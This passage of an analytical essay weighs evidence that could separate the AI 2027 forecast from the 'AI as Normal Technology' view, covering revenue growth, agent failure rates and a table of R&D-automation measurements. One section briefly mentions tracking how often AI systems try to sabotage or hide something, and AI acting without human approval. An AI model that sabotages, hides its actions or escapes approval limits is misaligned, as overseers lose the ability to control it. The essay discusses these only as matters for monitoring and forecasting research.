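Both sides made the forecast about science, but they were not equally sure of it, so its failure would still be evidence for one view over the other. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor gave it a 95 percent chance of holding and AI 2027 gave it 60 percent. Success would then favour Narayanan and Kapoor by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. Failure would favour AI 2027 by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1. These percentages are invented, but any similar pair would make failure much stronger evidence than success.

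Narayanan could fairly reply that mathematics is the wrong place to look for such a failure, because a proof in Lean is among the easiest kinds of work to verify. He would find it much harder to reconcile his view with a discovery in biology or economics that needed new experiments and answered a question chosen by AI.

### What would count against the normal-technology view?

If neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough can count against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, it is a forecast only if other results can.

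Slow adoption so far is only modest evidence for AI as Normal Technology, because AI 2027 predicted something similar. It forecast that agents would struggle to attract users in 2025, and both described offices that had hardly changed by late 2026.

Critics can also declare Narayanan and Kapoor wrong too easily. One of Newman's readers wrote that he wouldn't call AI a normal technology even if it spread slowly, generalised poorly from benchmarks and never became radically superhuman. Those three conditions are nearly everything that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, so he was objecting to the word "normal".

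Narayanan and Kapoor have named some results that would count against their view, including strong AGI within ten years, self-improving AI, and AI that clearly outperforms trained people at forecasting or persuasion.

Revenue could provide another test, though Narayanan and Kapoor have not proposed it. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May 2026. If revenue kept growing as it had over the previous few months, it would equal the world's whole economic output by early 2028, so growth has to slow, and the question is when. The AI 2027 team estimates that revenue is currently multiplying by five to seven each year. Two more years of that would bring Anthropic to between $1.2 trillion and $2.3 trillion a year, more than any company earns today.

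Sales on that scale could not come mainly from programmers and enthusiastic early customers. Hospitals, banks, factories and governments would also have to spend heavily on AI, and they would be unlikely to do that for a tool their staff barely used. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that growth will slow long before sales reach that level, as AI companies run out of customers who can adopt quickly. A slowdown would be weaker evidence than continued growth, because a chip shortage could also cause one. Wiblin notes that the price of renting a 2022 AI chip rose by about 50 percent in the months after December 2025, a sign that demand was growing faster than supply.

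### Measurements that could separate the two views

The joint essay promised such measurements, and one disagreement in it is a good candidate. AI 2027 expects developers to fix mistakes like the botched flight booking much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Researchers could give new models the same kinds of errands every year, on websites nobody had prepared for the test, and count the serious failures. The results would favour AI 2027 if such failures had almost vanished by 2030, and AI as Normal Technology if scores kept rising but one booking in 50 still went badly wrong.

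If Narayanan and Kapoor's Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows that agents could transform an occupation, it would be informative to measure how long the occupation then takes to change. AI 2027 suggests a short delay, at least once AI can help with its own adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long one. The weakness of this test is that someone has to decide beforehand how capable the agents must be. Otherwise, whenever an occupation fails to change, people can say that the agents weren't good enough yet.

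The most detailed proposal concerns AI companies themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 things that companies, governments or outside researchers could track, including how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes on computing power, what AI systems may do without a person's approval, and how often those systems try to sabotage or hide something. Several of these measurements would help settle the dispute between the two teams, though the paper wasn't designed for that and neither team took part in it.

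| Measurement | Result that would favour AI 2027 | Result that would favour the normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone compared with people and AI together, on open-ended research | AI does as well or better alone | Mixed teams keep a clear lead |
| Number of researchers | Falls while progress speeds up | Stays level or grows with progress |
| Researchers' time | Very little goes on directing or checking AI | More and more goes on directing and checking AI |
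| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster every year | Falls at a steady or slowing rate |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Come to include choosing research and starting large training runs | Stay limited to routine work |

The comparison between AI alone and mixed teams is probably the most useful, because it bears directly on whether people are still holding research back. There is already some evidence on one part of it. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts. The AI 2027 team reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts in research taste. But both tests used questions with checkable answers, so they don't show that AI could choose a good problem when nobody knows what a good answer would look like.

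The other measurements are easier to misread. Companies might keep hiring researchers after AI has made most of them unnecessary, because they are rich and want to keep talented people away from competitors. The share of spending that goes on computing power, which Chan and colleagues suggest as a sign of automation, could rise just because chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend looking at several measurements together. If a company let AI start its own training runs while its researchers spent less time checking the results, that would be hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that firms will keep people in control.

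Most of this information belongs to the companies, which may not want competitors, regulators or the public to see it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Reports would also have to be frequent, because a government that received figures every quarter would see only three sets during AI 2027's nine-month takeoff.
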